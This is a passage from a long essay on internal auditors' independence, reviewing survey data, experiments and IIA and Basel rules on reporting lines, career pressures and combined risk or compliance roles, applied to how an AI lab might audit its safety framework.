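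There are good practical reasons for auditors to do some advisory work. Roussy notes that it is usually quicker and cheaper than a full audit, and that managers find it less threatening. Auditors can also step in early enough to prevent problems. An AI lab that asked its auditors to comment on a new release process before the first launch would probably learn more than one that had them inspect ten launches afterwards.

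Advice normally goes to the manager who asked for it. Roussy says advisory work involves no systematic reporting to the audit committee, and that most of internal audit's work should therefore be assurance. An auditor who becomes a trusted adviser may learn far more about the company while the directors learn less. Christopher and colleagues counted it as a threat to independence if people saw the auditor as management's "partner", especially alongside other threats.

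IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2026) suggests ways for auditors to keep their access without becoming management's partners. They could sit on the steering committees of high-risk projects without a vote, and offer advisory services to make internal audit better known. It also warns against a "pliable" chief audit executive who puts working relationships ahead of objectivity. A board could go further and require auditors to tell the audit committee about any serious problem they discover while giving advice. Some managers would stop asking for advice as a result, and the audit committee might want to know which managers had done so.

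### How independent does an auditor need to be?

Sceptics are right that employment puts pressure on auditors and that reporting lines can't remove it. But "cannot be independent" goes too far if it means that employed auditors never report what their employer wants to hide. In 2002 internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud that its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed, even though the head of internal audit reported to the finance chief, who was behind the fraud. *Les vérificateurs internes « sur la crête »* (Everett, Neu and Rahaman, 2012) uses the case as an example both of whistleblowing and of how politics can undermine an auditor's independence. One case doesn't prove that the system works, but it shows that an employee can sometimes find what an outside firm has missed.

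Defenders of internal audit often point out that companies pay their external auditors too. External auditors also rely on the client for information. In *How auditees facilitate and influence the audit engagement*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former auditors who now dealt with auditors on their employer's behalf. They used their knowledge of how audits work to influence them, for example by filtering information and bonding with the audit team. Hiring an outside firm therefore doesn't remove the auditor's dependence on the client for information. It does reduce the career pressure, because a firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, although the partner in charge of a large account may still fear losing it.

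This reply shows that external auditors have some of the same weaknesses, but not that employed auditors are independent. A sceptic can consistently distrust both. The better reply is that independence comes in degrees. A chief audit executive whose pay the audit committee sets, who has no prospect of a management job and who talks to the committee's chair every month is more independent than one who hopes to become finance chief. Neither is completely free of their employer, but a board should treat them differently.

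The sceptics' best answer is that outsiders can't see how independent internal auditors are. Studies have found that investors and other outsiders have more confidence in an organisation if it has internal auditors, but they can't see whether the auditors' work is any good. Roussy therefore warns of an "illusion of control", and a weak audit function may be worse than none. If an AI lab cites its internal auditors as evidence that it follows its own safety policy, outsiders should want to know who sets the auditors' pay and where previous chief audit executives went next.

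Directors would do better to discount an employed auditor's clean reports more heavily than damaging findings. The auditor usually has little to gain from embarrassing the chief executive, so the board should take a damaging finding seriously. A clean report is weaker evidence, because a frightened, friendly or incurious auditor could also have written it. Before relying on a clean report, the committee should ask what the auditors chose not to examine, and why.

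## Does the reporting line change what internal auditors report?

The IIA expects internal auditors to report more freely when they answer to the audit committee. Researchers have tested this by giving auditors invented cases and by studying companies' accounts. Outsiders do trust internal audit more when it reports to the committee, but the auditors don't reliably become tougher, and in one experiment they became more timid. There is better, though still limited, evidence that their reporting depends instead on how much influence management keeps despite the formal reporting line, especially whether the chief executive helps to pick the chief audit executive.

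### Who chief audit executives report to now

The latest figures come from the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, a late-2025 survey of the heads of internal audit at 373 organisations, 84% of them in the US. The table shows their main functional and administrative reporting lines. The listed and private companies in it exclude financial firms, which the survey treats as a separate group.

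| Type of organisation | Functional line to audit committee or board | Administrative line to chief executive, president or political body | To finance chief | To another executive | To audit committee or board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 95% | 9% | 78% | 11% | 2% |
| Private companies | 83% | 7% | 65% | 28% | Under 2% |
| Financial firms | 95% | 47% | 21% | 28% | 4% |
| Nonprofits | 79% | 27% | 33% | 37% | 3% |
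| Public sector | 67% | 60% | 9% | 25% | 6% |
| All | 85% | 35% | 38% | 23% | 4% |

Almost every listed company has the functional reporting line the IIA asks for. But internal audit reports administratively to the finance chief at 78% of them, an arrangement the IIA would rather avoid, and to the chief executive at only 9%. Financial firms are about five times as likely as other listed companies to have it report to the chief executive. This may be partly because bank supervisors prefer that arrangement, although financial firms also include insurers and asset managers.

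*What Lies Beneath the Pulse*, a column in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, called the overall share of chief audit executives reporting to the chief executive "not good enough" when it was 35% in the 2025 edition. The share is still 35%, so the new Standards don't seem to have changed many reporting lines in their first year.

The 95% figure for functional reporting is probably too high. The Internal Audit Foundation defined functional reporting as oversight that includes the chief audit executive's evaluation and pay, but in Rittenberg's 2015 survey, only about half of chief audit executives said that the board was ultimately responsible for evaluating them. Many respondents presumably name the audit committee because it does some of what the definition lists. Chief audit executives do see the committee regularly. In the past year, 89% had attended all of its meetings, and just over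 half of the committees had met more than four times.

An AI lab without listed shares would count as a private company, and the figures for private companies are uncertain because only 29 took part, about four of them in the information industry.

### Lenders and investors believe in the audit committee

James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* (2003). They thought in-house audit departments that reported to senior management were less able to prevent fraudulent accounts than those that reported solely to the audit committee. A company could therefore have a financial reason to care about the reporting line, since a lender who doubts its accounts may charge more or refuse the loan.

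James compared two extremes, however, and most companies combine them. *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions* describes an experiment closer to the IIA's model. The participants were 84 MBA students standing in for small investors. Some read about a company whose chief audit executive reported to the audit committee on strategic matters and to the chief executive on administrative ones. Others read about a company where both lines ran to the finance chief. The students found the company's disclosures significantly more credible when the chief audit executive reported to the audit committee and the chief executive. But the experiment changed both lines at once, so it doesn't show whether a company that already reports functionally to its audit committee would gain anything by moving the administrative line away from the finance chief.

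Neither group could see the auditors at work, so their confidence may be the illusion of control that Roussy warns about.

### When the audit committee makes auditors more cautious

The experiment that most challenges the standard view is Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*. It asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a case. The researchers varied whether the auditors would report to the audit committee or to management, and how much fraud risk the case contained. Auditors gave lower ratings when they were reporting to the audit committee, although the IIA's reasoning implies that auditors freed from management should be more willing to raise the alarm.

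The researchers found that the auditors lowered their risk ratings because they felt more personally threatened by reporting high risk to the committee than to management. This may be because a manager can discuss a warning, correct it and perhaps forget it, whereas directors will question the chief executive, who will want to know who raised it. A false alarm is also far more embarrassing in front of people who can end the auditor's career.

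A reporting line to the board removes some pressure on internal auditors, but it also adds pressure from the committee itself. It doesn't follow that auditors should report to management, because directors can only use the information that reaches them. A manager who gets a frank warning about fraud may withhold it, and a committee that gets a toned-down version still knows more than one that hears nothing. Norman and colleagues measured how auditors rated the risk, but not how likely management was to pass the rating on.

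Their result suggests that a committee should make reporting bad news routine. A high rating would stand out less if the chief audit executive spoke to the chair every month and rated every major risk each quarter than if the two met only twice a year. This is an inference from the auditors' fear, and the experiment didn't test it.

Norman and colleagues also asked internal auditors to split the fraud risk into parts before judging it, as researchers had done with external auditors. This didn't have the same effects on internal auditors, or bring the expected benefits. A board shouldn't assume that a technique that improves an outside firm's judgement will also improve its internal auditors' judgement.

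Another experiment, completed in 2012, supported the IIA's position. Practising internal auditors assessed a company's risks in a case where the chief audit executive reported mainly to either management or the chair of the audit committee. Auditors rated the risk of control failures higher when the chief audit executive reported mainly to the committee's chair. Their fraud ratings, the subject of Norman and colleagues' experiment, were also higher, but the difference was only marginally significant.

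The 2012 experiment also varied what internal auditors would tell the public. Auditors gave higher fraud ratings when they expected to publish their own conclusion on the company's controls than when they expected to publish only a description of their activities, or nothing. Being accountable to readers outside the company seems to have made them more careful. This is a reason for an AI lab to ask its internal auditors to publish a conclusion, rather than only mention in its annual report that it has internal auditors.

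Two experiments on similar people produced opposite results, so the effect of a reporting line may depend on details such as how frightening the committee seems in the case. If it does, an average effect would be of little use to a particular board. The experiments also used invented companies, and participants didn't risk their jobs or have to face the finance chief afterwards. The results could therefore easily underestimate both the pressure from management and the fear of the committee.

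### Auditors who hope to become managers

When a company uses internal audit as a stepping stone to other jobs, researchers call it a management training ground. Christopher and colleagues counted this practice as a threat to independence. The hope of promotion may influence auditors at such a company more than the reporting line does.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, tested the two influences together on 79 experienced internal auditors from the gambling industry. In their case, management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. Half of the versions described internal audit as a training ground, and within each half the auditors reported either to management or to the committee. This two-by-two design can show whether one influence matters only when the other is present.

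In this study, the reporting line made no significant difference to how auditors assessed the investment's risks unless internal audit was a training ground. In that case, auditors who reported to senior management shifted their assessments towards what management wanted. They also gave the investment a more favourable overall recommendation whenever internal audit was a training ground.

The third result weakens this account a little. Across the experiment, auditors recommended the investment more strongly to the audit committee than to management, even though it was management that wanted it. Hoos and colleagues hadn't expected this. Perhaps auditors felt they had to defend the company's plans to the directors, which would fit the protective attitude Roussy found in her interviews, or perhaps the result was due to chance. With only about 20 auditors in each of the four groups, the experiment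 could have missed a real effect, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". The auditors were also advising on an investment, which is a different job from reporting that a control has failed.

An earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), summarised by Hoos and colleagues, found that internal auditors were less objective when they expected to move into senior management. Giving the audit committee more power over those promotions also reduced their objectivity, perhaps because they tried to please the committee instead. This is a concern for boards that would use that power to stop auditors from trying to please executives.

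Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, did not find the training-ground effect. The study compared future managers with career auditors among experienced internal auditors in the US and India, some reporting to the audit committee's chair and some to the finance chief. Chacko predicted that career auditors would be stricter, but the two groups judged fraud and control risk similarly, and the difference between them did not depend on who received the report. This could be consistent with the earlier results, since ambition may affect a fraud-risk rating less than it affects advice on an investment that the boss is known to want. The earlier effect could also be fragile.

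A strong relationship with the audit committee doesn't seem to make internal auditors more willing to report problems either. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) describes an Australian experiment in which it did not change how willing auditors were to report a breakdown in risk procedures.

The subject of a finding may matter more than who receives it. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* reports an experiment in which internal auditors judged whether a deficiency was a material weakness, a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. They were less likely to say so when the problem was the "tone at the top", the example that executives set, than when it was a fault in a particular process. This is partly because a missing signature is easier to document than a chief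 executive's attitude, but it is also what one would expect if auditors were reluctant to criticize the chief executive. At an AI lab where executives treat the safety policy as optional, auditors might well report the tests left unfinished as a result without mentioning the executives' attitude.

### Measuring independence in real companies

In experiments, researchers assign the reporting line at random, but they measure only the auditor's judgement. To see whether independent auditors improve anything, researchers have to compare real companies and measure independence using information visible outside the company.

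*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) began with the disappointing results of earlier work. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) had scored companies' internal audit for the years 2000 to 2005 by adding up several equally weighted features of competence and independence, and found only mixed evidence that companies with high scores had better financial reporting. One reason may be that, in a sum, auditors' training can make up for a missing reporting line to the audit committee. In practice, their training may do little good if the finance chief can silence them.

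Another problem was that researchers usually measured independence by whether internal audit formally reported to the audit committee. But in an earlier study of audit committees' oversight, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) had found that 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that it did. If nearly every company has the same formal reporting line, that line cannot explain why some have better accounts than others. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* warns that the formal line may capture only a "ceremonial structure".

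Abbott and colleagues therefore measured influence. They surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, about the 2009 financial year. They compared the audit committee's influence over internal audit with management's across several aspects of oversight. Suppose two companies both say that internal audit reports to the audit committee. At one, the committee decides the auditors' budget and would decide whether to replace their head. At the other, the finance chief makes both decisions and tells the committee afterwards. Measuring relative influence reveals the large difference between these companies, which a yes-or-no measure of the reporting line would miss.

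The researchers also looked at two other threats to independence: using internal audit as a training ground and giving an outside firm a large role. The second is a threat because in-house auditors whom contractors could easily replace may not want to annoy the managers who would save money by replacing them.

They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the people in the internal audit budget, assuming that better auditors cost more. The measure is crude, since auditors also cost more in New York than in Arkansas, but it is hard for a respondent to exaggerate.

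They used abnormal accruals as one sign of poor financial reporting. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because accountants record some income and expenses before the money moves. If a customer receives goods in December and pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. These adjustments, called accruals, involve estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and a manager who wants to report a better year can skew the estimates. Researchers predict the normal accruals for a company in that position and treat the rest as abnormal. Large abnormal accruals can have innocent causes, such as rapid change in the business, but on average they are a warning sign.

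The last step was to let competence and independence work together. In simplified form, the model is:

reporting quality = a + b × competence + c × independence + d × (competence × independence) + other factors

The term with d measures any effect the two have only in combination. The reasoning comes from research on external auditors, who must first find a misstatement and then be willing to insist that it be corrected.

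Independence adds more to what the committee learns when the audit team is skilled. Suppose a company's accounts contain ten errors, of which a skilled team finds eight and a weak team finds two. If managers persuade the skilled team to drop three-quarters of its findings, the committee hears about two errors, as many as it would hear about from a weak team that reported everything. Complete independence therefore adds six findings to the skilled team's report. If managers suppress the same share of the weak team's findings, independence adds only one and a half on average.

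Abbott and colleagues found in companies' accounts that internal audit improved financial reporting only where it was both competent and independent. If the same logic holds for AI labs, a lab would gain very little from giving its auditors a perfect reporting line to the board when none of them could read a model's test logs.

### Misconduct and the missing effect of objectivity

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied fraud, bribery and misleading disclosure by executives that had led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Department of Justice, or to a settled shareholder lawsuit. Ege used the IIA's confidential survey data to score the quality of internal audit at 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. The scores covered the auditors' experience, certification and training, the size of the team, its use as a training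 ground and its reporting relationship with the audit committee. Ege then split quality into competence and objectivity using factor analysis, which groups survey answers that tend to move together.

Ege found that companies with better internal audit had less misconduct. Misconduct occurred in 9.9% of the company-years studied, and a company whose internal audit was one standard deviation better than average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have it. For a company that was average in every other respect, the risk was 1.6%, and better internal audit was associated with a fall of half a percentage point. Both comparisons imply a reduction of roughly 25% to 30%.

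But competence accounted for that result, and Ege found no significant link between objectivity and misconduct. Taken at face value, this weakens the case for focusing on reporting lines, and a board that can afford only one improvement might prefer to hire more competent auditors.

This result calls for some caution because objectivity is harder to measure in a survey than certificates are. Ege cites an audit committee member at a Nasdaq company who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but "In reality, he reports to the CEO." The company might well have scored high on objectivity in a questionnaire.

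The outcome also counts only misconduct that came to light. Objective auditors could deter some executives and expose others. If they prevented ten frauds and helped uncover ten that would have stayed hidden, the number of known cases would not change, and objectivity would appear to have no effect. The same problem applies to competence, but a reputation for skill may deter more executives than a reputation for objectivity, since those who plan a fraud probably expect to keep the auditor loyal to them.

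Ege and Abbott et al. both found that internal auditors' competence matters, but they differ on whether it matters without independence. Abbott et al. measured independence more finely.

### The chief executive's part in choosing the auditor

*CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* examines the chief executive's role in appointing the chief audit executive (CAE), who heads internal audit. It combines a survey with the annual reports of 307 companies listed in London, and uses accruals to measure the quality of their accounts, much as Abbott and colleagues did. Competent and independent internal audit was associated with better accounts only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the CAE.

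This is probably the most useful of these results for boards, because it concerns a decision they can change at the next vacancy, but it is easy to read too much into it. A domineering chief executive may insist on choosing the auditor and also press the accountants to report a higher profit. If the same personality explains both, keeping the chief executive out of the interviews would not change the accounts. "Involvement" can also mean anything from reading a shortlist to choosing the auditor, and a board that asks the chief executive for comments may not run the same risk as one that lets the chief executive choose.

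### Careful boards have better auditors and better accounts

All the comparisons between companies are hard to interpret because whatever led a company to choose its reporting line may also affect its results. Directors who want to know the truth will probably insist on a strong audit committee, pay for good auditors and tolerate less manipulation of the accounts. Their companies will look better in the data even if the reporting line has no effect. The bias can also run the other way, since a company that has just had a scandal may strengthen its internal audit while the old problems are still coming out.

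Ege controlled for measurable differences in the quality of boards, audit committees and external auditors, which addresses part of this problem. But whether a committee's members want to hear bad news is much harder to measure than how many of them are independent.

Ege also compared companies before and after their misconduct became public with similar companies that had none. The offenders had weaker internal audit beforehand and hired more experienced and better-certified auditors afterwards, but their auditors' objectivity did not change significantly compared with the others. This shows that companies under scrutiny thought competence was worth improving, or at least worth being seen to improve. New certificates are easy to show to a prosecutor, while it is harder for a chief executive to give up control over the auditor's career. When the drug company Amgen settled a case over illegal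 marketing, for example, it agreed to an internal audit programme with a yearly plan, competent auditors and oversight of corrective action.

A rule that forced every company to change its reporting line at once would give a much cleaner test, because the change would not be limited to companies with careful boards. The US has come close to such a rule twice. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the SEC asked for comments on making audit committees responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the internal auditor. Ege reports that most commenters opposed the idea and the SEC dropped it. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* reports that in 2013 the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed requiring its listed companies to have internal audit overseen by the audit committee, then shelved the proposal when companies objected to the cost. The New York Stock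 Exchange has required internal audit since 2006, but that requirement does not settle who controls the auditors.

The data are also getting old. Ege's end in 2009, and Abbott and colleagues' come from that year, when US companies were putting much of their internal audit effort into testing controls over financial reporting. That focus should have made a link between internal audit and the accounts unusually easy to find. Internal auditors who spend the year on data centres and model security have less chance of improving the accruals.

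This is the largest gap for AI labs. Researchers study accounts because they can calculate abnormal accruals from what companies publish in a standard form, without asking permission. There is no comparable figure for safety tests that staff skipped or risk estimates that executives rounded down. Ege also found that better internal audit was associated with less bribery and other non-accounting misconduct, but bribery is a crime that prosecutors look for. Releasing a model before the tests are finished may violate only the company's own policy, and outsiders may never hear of it.

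### Hiring, firing, pay and the finance chief

The evidence is strongest for giving the board a real say in hiring. The UK code leaves the appointment to the audit committee's chair, and the London results favour this over the IIA's procedure. Those results cover one country and one kind of outcome, so a board can still reasonably ask the chief executive for an opinion, but it should find the candidates itself.

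None of these studies isolates the effect of the power to dismiss the head of internal audit. The argument for giving that power to the audit committee rests on the surveys of pressure on auditors and on common sense, and both seem to me good enough to act on.

Dismissals are also rare, and companies tend to describe them as resignations, so they are hard to study. Norman and colleagues' experiment suggests that an auditor whom only the committee can dismiss has less to fear from executives but may have more to fear from the committee. A committee can reduce that fear by putting the reasons for any dismissal in writing and letting the auditor respond before it votes.

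Researchers have not compared auditors whose bonus the audit committee sets with auditors whose bonus the chief executive sets. The IIA therefore had no such evidence when it moved the decision to management in 2024, and there is none to support the stricter codes that leave it with the committee. Abbott and colleagues' results give some indirect support for leaving it with the committee, since control over pay is one way management can influence internal audit. Researchers have paid more attention to promotion than to bonuses. Two experiments found that auditors who expect management jobs are less objective, and one found no difference. A board that worries about the auditor's bonus should probably also ask whether the auditor hopes to move into management.

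The case against having internal audit report to the finance chief rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In one experiment, investors distrusted a company whose internal auditors reported to the finance chief both functionally and administratively, but hardly any listed company has that arrangement. Internal audit commonly reports functionally to the audit committee and administratively to the finance chief, and none of these studies shows what happens when a company moves only the administrative line to the chief executive. There is still a plain conflict of interest when auditors examine the accounts, because the accounts are the finance chief's own work.

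The finance chief's conflict of interest is less clear when internal auditors examine a lab's safety tests, which the finance chief doesn't run. A finance chief who is counting on the revenue is hardly neutral, but the chief executive could have a greater conflict in this sort of audit.

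## Can the head of internal audit also run risk or compliance?

Many chief audit executives also run another function, such as compliance or enterprise risk management (ERM), the process a company uses to identify its main risks and decide what to do about them. A better reporting line doesn't help much, because the conflict of interest comes from auditing their own work.

Suppose a chief audit executive who also runs compliance has written a rule that staff must check new suppliers against sanctions lists. A good auditor would ask whether the rule should cover existing suppliers too. The executive settled that question months ago and may not think to reopen it. The IIA calls this self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective on one's own work. Even if the executive notices the gap, they have a reason to play it down, because the mistake was their own. Giving the audit to a junior colleague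 doesn't solve the problem, because the colleague would have to criticise their boss.

### What the IIA requires

The IIA doesn't ban the chief audit executive from also running risk or compliance. It recognises that a new regulation may require controls at short notice, and that a company may be too small to afford a separate compliance department. Sometimes the chief audit executive knows more than anyone else about managing the risks of a new line of business.

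Standard 7.1 requires chief audit executives to discuss with the board and senior management any current or proposed role that could impair internal audit's independence, or appear to, and to advise them on safeguards. As an essential condition, the board must acknowledge the impairment when it approves the role and work out the safeguards with management and the chief audit executive.

If the chief audit executive has an ongoing role in risk or compliance, they must record the responsibilities, the nature of the work and the safeguards in the internal audit charter. The company also needs another source of assurance on that area, such as a competent outside firm that reports independently to the board.

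When the chief audit executive takes on such a role temporarily, an independent third party must provide assurance on the area during the role and for 12 months afterwards. The chief audit executive must also have a plan to hand the duties back to management. If a chief audit executive runs compliance from January to June 2027, the outside assurance must continue until the end of June 2028. Under Standard 2.2, the presumption that auditors can't be objective about an activity they used to run also lasts 12 months.

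The IIA accepts that a year may be too short and advises chief audit executives to discuss this with the board. A fixed period is easy to check, but it runs from the end of the job, and decisions the auditor made in that job often stay in force for longer. If the company still uses the sanctions rule in 2029, the person who wrote it can audit it without breaking the 12-month rule.

Standard 7.1 is also unclear about what the third party has to do. Under the requirement, the third party provides the assurance, but under the IIA's advice on the same standard, it only oversees the work. If oversight is enough, a company's own auditors could do most of the testing, which would be much cheaper. A company also has a reason to call a role ongoing rather than temporary, because only a temporary role requires a plan for handing the duties back. The company would have to keep paying for other assurance,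 but the arrangement could last indefinitely.

Lee Health, a health system in Florida, has put compliance and internal audit under one executive, Jeff Pigott. According to Compliance Chief 360's *Can Chief Compliance Officers Wear Multiple Hats?*, the two functions have separate work plans and board reports, and Pigott planned to hire an outside firm to assess compliance. The separate reports help directors distinguish compliance's own checks from an audit. But because Pigott oversees both teams, only the outside assessment would give the board an independent view of compliance.

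### Stricter rules for banks and UK financial firms

The Basel Committee wants to keep banks' internal auditors out of such roles altogether. Auditors should not design, select, implement or operate specific controls, although senior management may ask for their input. A bank's auditors could comment on a draft limit for property loans, but a manager would have to set it. The Committee also expects internal auditors to review the risk management function and assess how effective compliance is, so a chief audit executive who ran either function would be responsible for auditing their own work.

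In the UK and Ireland, Principle 12 of the Chartered IIA's code sets a similar rule for financial firms: internal audit should be neither responsible for, nor part of, risk management, compliance, finance or other control functions. For other companies and for charities, separation is best practice but not a firm expectation. If they combine the roles, the audit committee should make sure the extra duties leave enough time for auditing, that safeguards protect the chief audit executive's independence from management, and that the charter records the arrangement.

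The code describes the problem more bluntly than the IIA's Standards do, but its remedy is weaker. In it, the Chartered IIA tells audit committees that a chief audit executive "is not able to make an objective assessment" of functions they run, but says only that an outside assessment "may be desirable". Standard 7.1 requires some alternative source of assurance. Because the code applies alongside the Standards, a company can't use the code's milder wording to avoid paying for a review.

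### Most chief audit executives have another job

In the Internal Audit Foundation's North American survey from late 2025, 86% of chief audit executives were responsible for at least one area outside internal audit. The table shows the most common of these areas. The Sarbanes-Oxley programme is the work a company does to comply with the US law on controls over financial reporting.

| Type of organisation | Any outside role | Fraud investigation | Ethics or whistleblower programme | ERM | Sarbanes-Oxley programme | Compliance |
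|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 93% | 48% | 24% | 47% | 80% | 30% |
| Private companies | 86% | 52% | 31% | 48% | 45% | 10% |
| Financial firms | 74% | 22% | 39% | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| Nonprofits | 91% | 59% | 38% | 35% | 6% | 26% |
| Public sector | 87% | 65% | 44% | 26% | 2% | 37% |
| All | 86% | 47% | 36% | 34% | 31% | 27% |

The 86% figure overstates the problem because some of these roles are much closer to auditing than others. Investigating a suspected fraud is a lot like an audit, and the investigator doesn't usually decide how the company should run its payments. ERM and compliance are more troubling because a board relies on internal audit to tell it whether they work. About a third of chief audit executives are responsible for ERM and about a quarter for compliance. Both shares are lower at financial firms than at listed companies, as one would expect if supervisors'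 rules have some effect.

The Institute of Internal Auditors got a much lower figure when it asked internal audit and risk staff worldwide a narrower question. 32% said that their head of internal audit oversaw a second-line function or had duties in one (30% in North America). Of those who said yes, 57% named ERM, 43% internal control and 39% compliance. Many respondents probably didn't think of fraud investigation or a whistleblower hotline as second-line work.

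In the same survey, 80% of respondents said their organisation had no shared responsibilities between the second and third lines that threatened internal audit's independence. The IIA concludes that the risk is limited in practice. But most of these respondents worked in organisations where the head of internal audit had no second-line role. The rest were judging an arrangement that they or their boss had accepted, so self-review bias would lead them to underestimate the problem.

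### Do these roles affect auditors' judgement?

The most direct evidence comes from an Australian experiment that de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam published in 2011. They mailed a case to the 300 certified internal auditors in the IIA's Australian branch, and 117 replied. In the case, a member of the internal audit staff at a large construction company finds a serious breakdown in the procedures for managing risk. Company policy requires the chief internal auditor to report it to the audit committee, but he could fix it quietly instead. The participants rated how likely he was to report it, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely).

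In half of the versions, Tim was heavily involved in ERM. He had helped develop the company's risk strategy and told the risk officer which procedures to adopt. In the other versions, a separate team managed risk and Tim only evaluated its work. The versions also differed in the strength of the audit committee and in the committee's relationship with internal audit.

The average rating was 7.19 when Tim had little involvement in ERM and 5.17 when he had a lot, a large and statistically significant difference. The strength of the audit committee made almost no difference. When Tim was heavily involved, the average ratings were 5.32 with a strong committee and 5.06 with a weak one. When he had little involvement, they were 7.11 with a strong committee and 7.30 with a weak one.

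The participants also thought that neither committee was likely to discover the breakdown on its own, rating the chances at 3.83 out of 9 for the strong committee and 3.32 for the weak one. This may explain why a strong committee didn't help, since however often its members meet Tim in private, he still has to choose to tell them about the breakdown.

However, the heavily involved Tim did more than the IIA allowed. A 2004 IIA position paper sorted ERM work into three kinds: core auditing, work auditors could do with safeguards (such as coordinating ERM), and work they should leave to management (such as deciding how much risk to accept). Tim did all three. He had also insisted on several of the cheaper procedures, which gave him an unusually strong reason to hide a failure. The experiment therefore can't show whether an auditor who stayed within the IIA's limits would be just as reluctant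 to report one.

The study also measured what auditors expected of a fictional colleague, Tim. De Zwaan and colleagues chose this approach because people answer sensitive questions more honestly when they are about somebody else. That may explain why auditors in the global survey seldom saw a threat to independence in their own organisation, while those in this study readily saw one in Tim's.

There is little other research on the subject. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of internal audit and risk management from 2004 to 2024. Only 15 concerned roles that auditors shouldn't take on, and many of those were about auditors who expected to become managers. One of the few exceptions, Nair and colleagues (2024), found that limiting auditors to an advisory role did not impair their independence or objectivity. But Nkansa and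 colleagues also cite a much older study, Plumlee (1985), as evidence that auditors misjudge controls they previously advised on.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Advice on a company's general approach to risk may do little harm, while an auditor who has suggested a particular control has a reason to defend it. More research on the safeguards would also be useful. De Zwaan and colleagues, for example, did not test whether Tim would have been more likely to report the breakdown if an outside firm had been due to review his work.

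### The case for combining the roles

The best argument for combining the roles is that a small company may otherwise have no compliance function at all. In the global survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors, 42% of internal audit functions had five people or fewer. A company with two auditors and no compliance officer probably gains more if one auditor sets up basic controls than if both report every year that the controls are missing.

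Expertise can be scarce in large companies too. Auditors know what makes a good control and have seen bad ones fail, so they can often design a new one faster than managers who have never done it. Tapestry Networks reports that companies already bring auditors into new projects earlier, and letting them write the controls would save a further round of comments. Respondents to the global survey also said that closer coordination between the second and third lines improved risk coverage and reduced duplicated work, although two teams can coordinate without reporting to the same person.

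Opponents can cite the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the Commission concluded in 2013 that the three-lines model had failed partly because banks had blurred the lines. It also blamed the dominance of revenue-earning staff over those in compliance, risk and audit. Separating those three functions would not have fixed that, and a single executive in charge of them might have had more influence.

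Combining the roles also saves less than it appears to, because a company that follows the Standards has to pay someone else to check whatever its chief audit executive runs, and the extra job takes time away from auditing. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 30% of chief audit executives said their funding was insufficient for their responsibilities, up from 22% a year earlier.

For a small company, letting the head of internal audit also run risk or compliance until a firm end date seems a reasonable compromise. The case is much weaker for a large company, which can afford a compliance officer.

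### An AI lab with one experienced auditor

Suppose an AI lab has grown from 100 to 800 employees in two years. Its board has adopted a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous abilities the lab will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The chief audit executive, who used to work at a bank, is the only employee with assurance experience. In January 2027 the chief executive asks her to write the framework's controls, such as who must approve the test results before a release, and to audit them later. Suppose also that very few outside firms understand both auditing and AI models.

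Under Standard 7.1, she must first discuss the likely impairment with the board and senior management. She proposes to run the controls until the end of September, when a new head of safety compliance will take over. An independent third party then has to provide the assurance until the end of September 2028. She can audit the controls herself from October 2028, 21 months after she started writing them. The lab may have released several models by then, but if it is still using her controls, she should leave the audit to somebody else for longer.

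An ordinary accounting firm could do part of the work. It could compare release dates with test records, check that the right people had approved the results and look for results changed afterwards. It probably couldn't judge whether the tests were designed well enough to reveal that a model could help someone attack a power grid, and the design of the controls is where the person who designed them most needs a second opinion.

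The lab could pair the accounting firm with a university AI researcher, as long as the researcher had not worked on the framework. On the looser reading of the 12-month rule, the lab's junior auditors could also do some of the testing under the firm's supervision. The audit committee should choose the reviewers and decide what they examine, because otherwise the chief audit executive could set the terms of a review of her own work.

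If the lab can't find anyone suitable, the chief audit executive must document and communicate why, what the lab did instead and how this affected the result. The IIA says that a function which does this may still conform with the principle behind a standard, even if it can't meet the standard itself. The lab could therefore be in fairly good standing with the IIA even though nobody independent had checked whether its safety tests were any good. The safeguards would be enough to show whether staff followed the controls, but not whether the controls were adequate. The board should treat the adequacy of the controls as unaudited when it decides whether to release a model.

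The lab would do better to follow the Basel Committee's approach. A senior researcher would write the controls and be responsible for them, and the chief audit executive would comment on the drafts. The first version might take a few weeks longer and be worse, but this would keep the only person at the lab who knows how to audit controls free to do so, and plenty of engineers could learn to write them. The chief audit executive would still have to confirm before an audit that her advice had not impaired her objectivity, which would be hard if the researcher had copied all her suggestions. A written record of which suggestions management accepted, and why, would help the audit committee judge her objectivity.

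## Can an outside assessment show that independence is real?

A company can state in its internal audit charter that the auditors answer to the board, and then let the finance chief decide what they examine. To catch such cases, the IIA requires an external quality assessment, a review of internal audit by qualified outsiders, at least once every five years.

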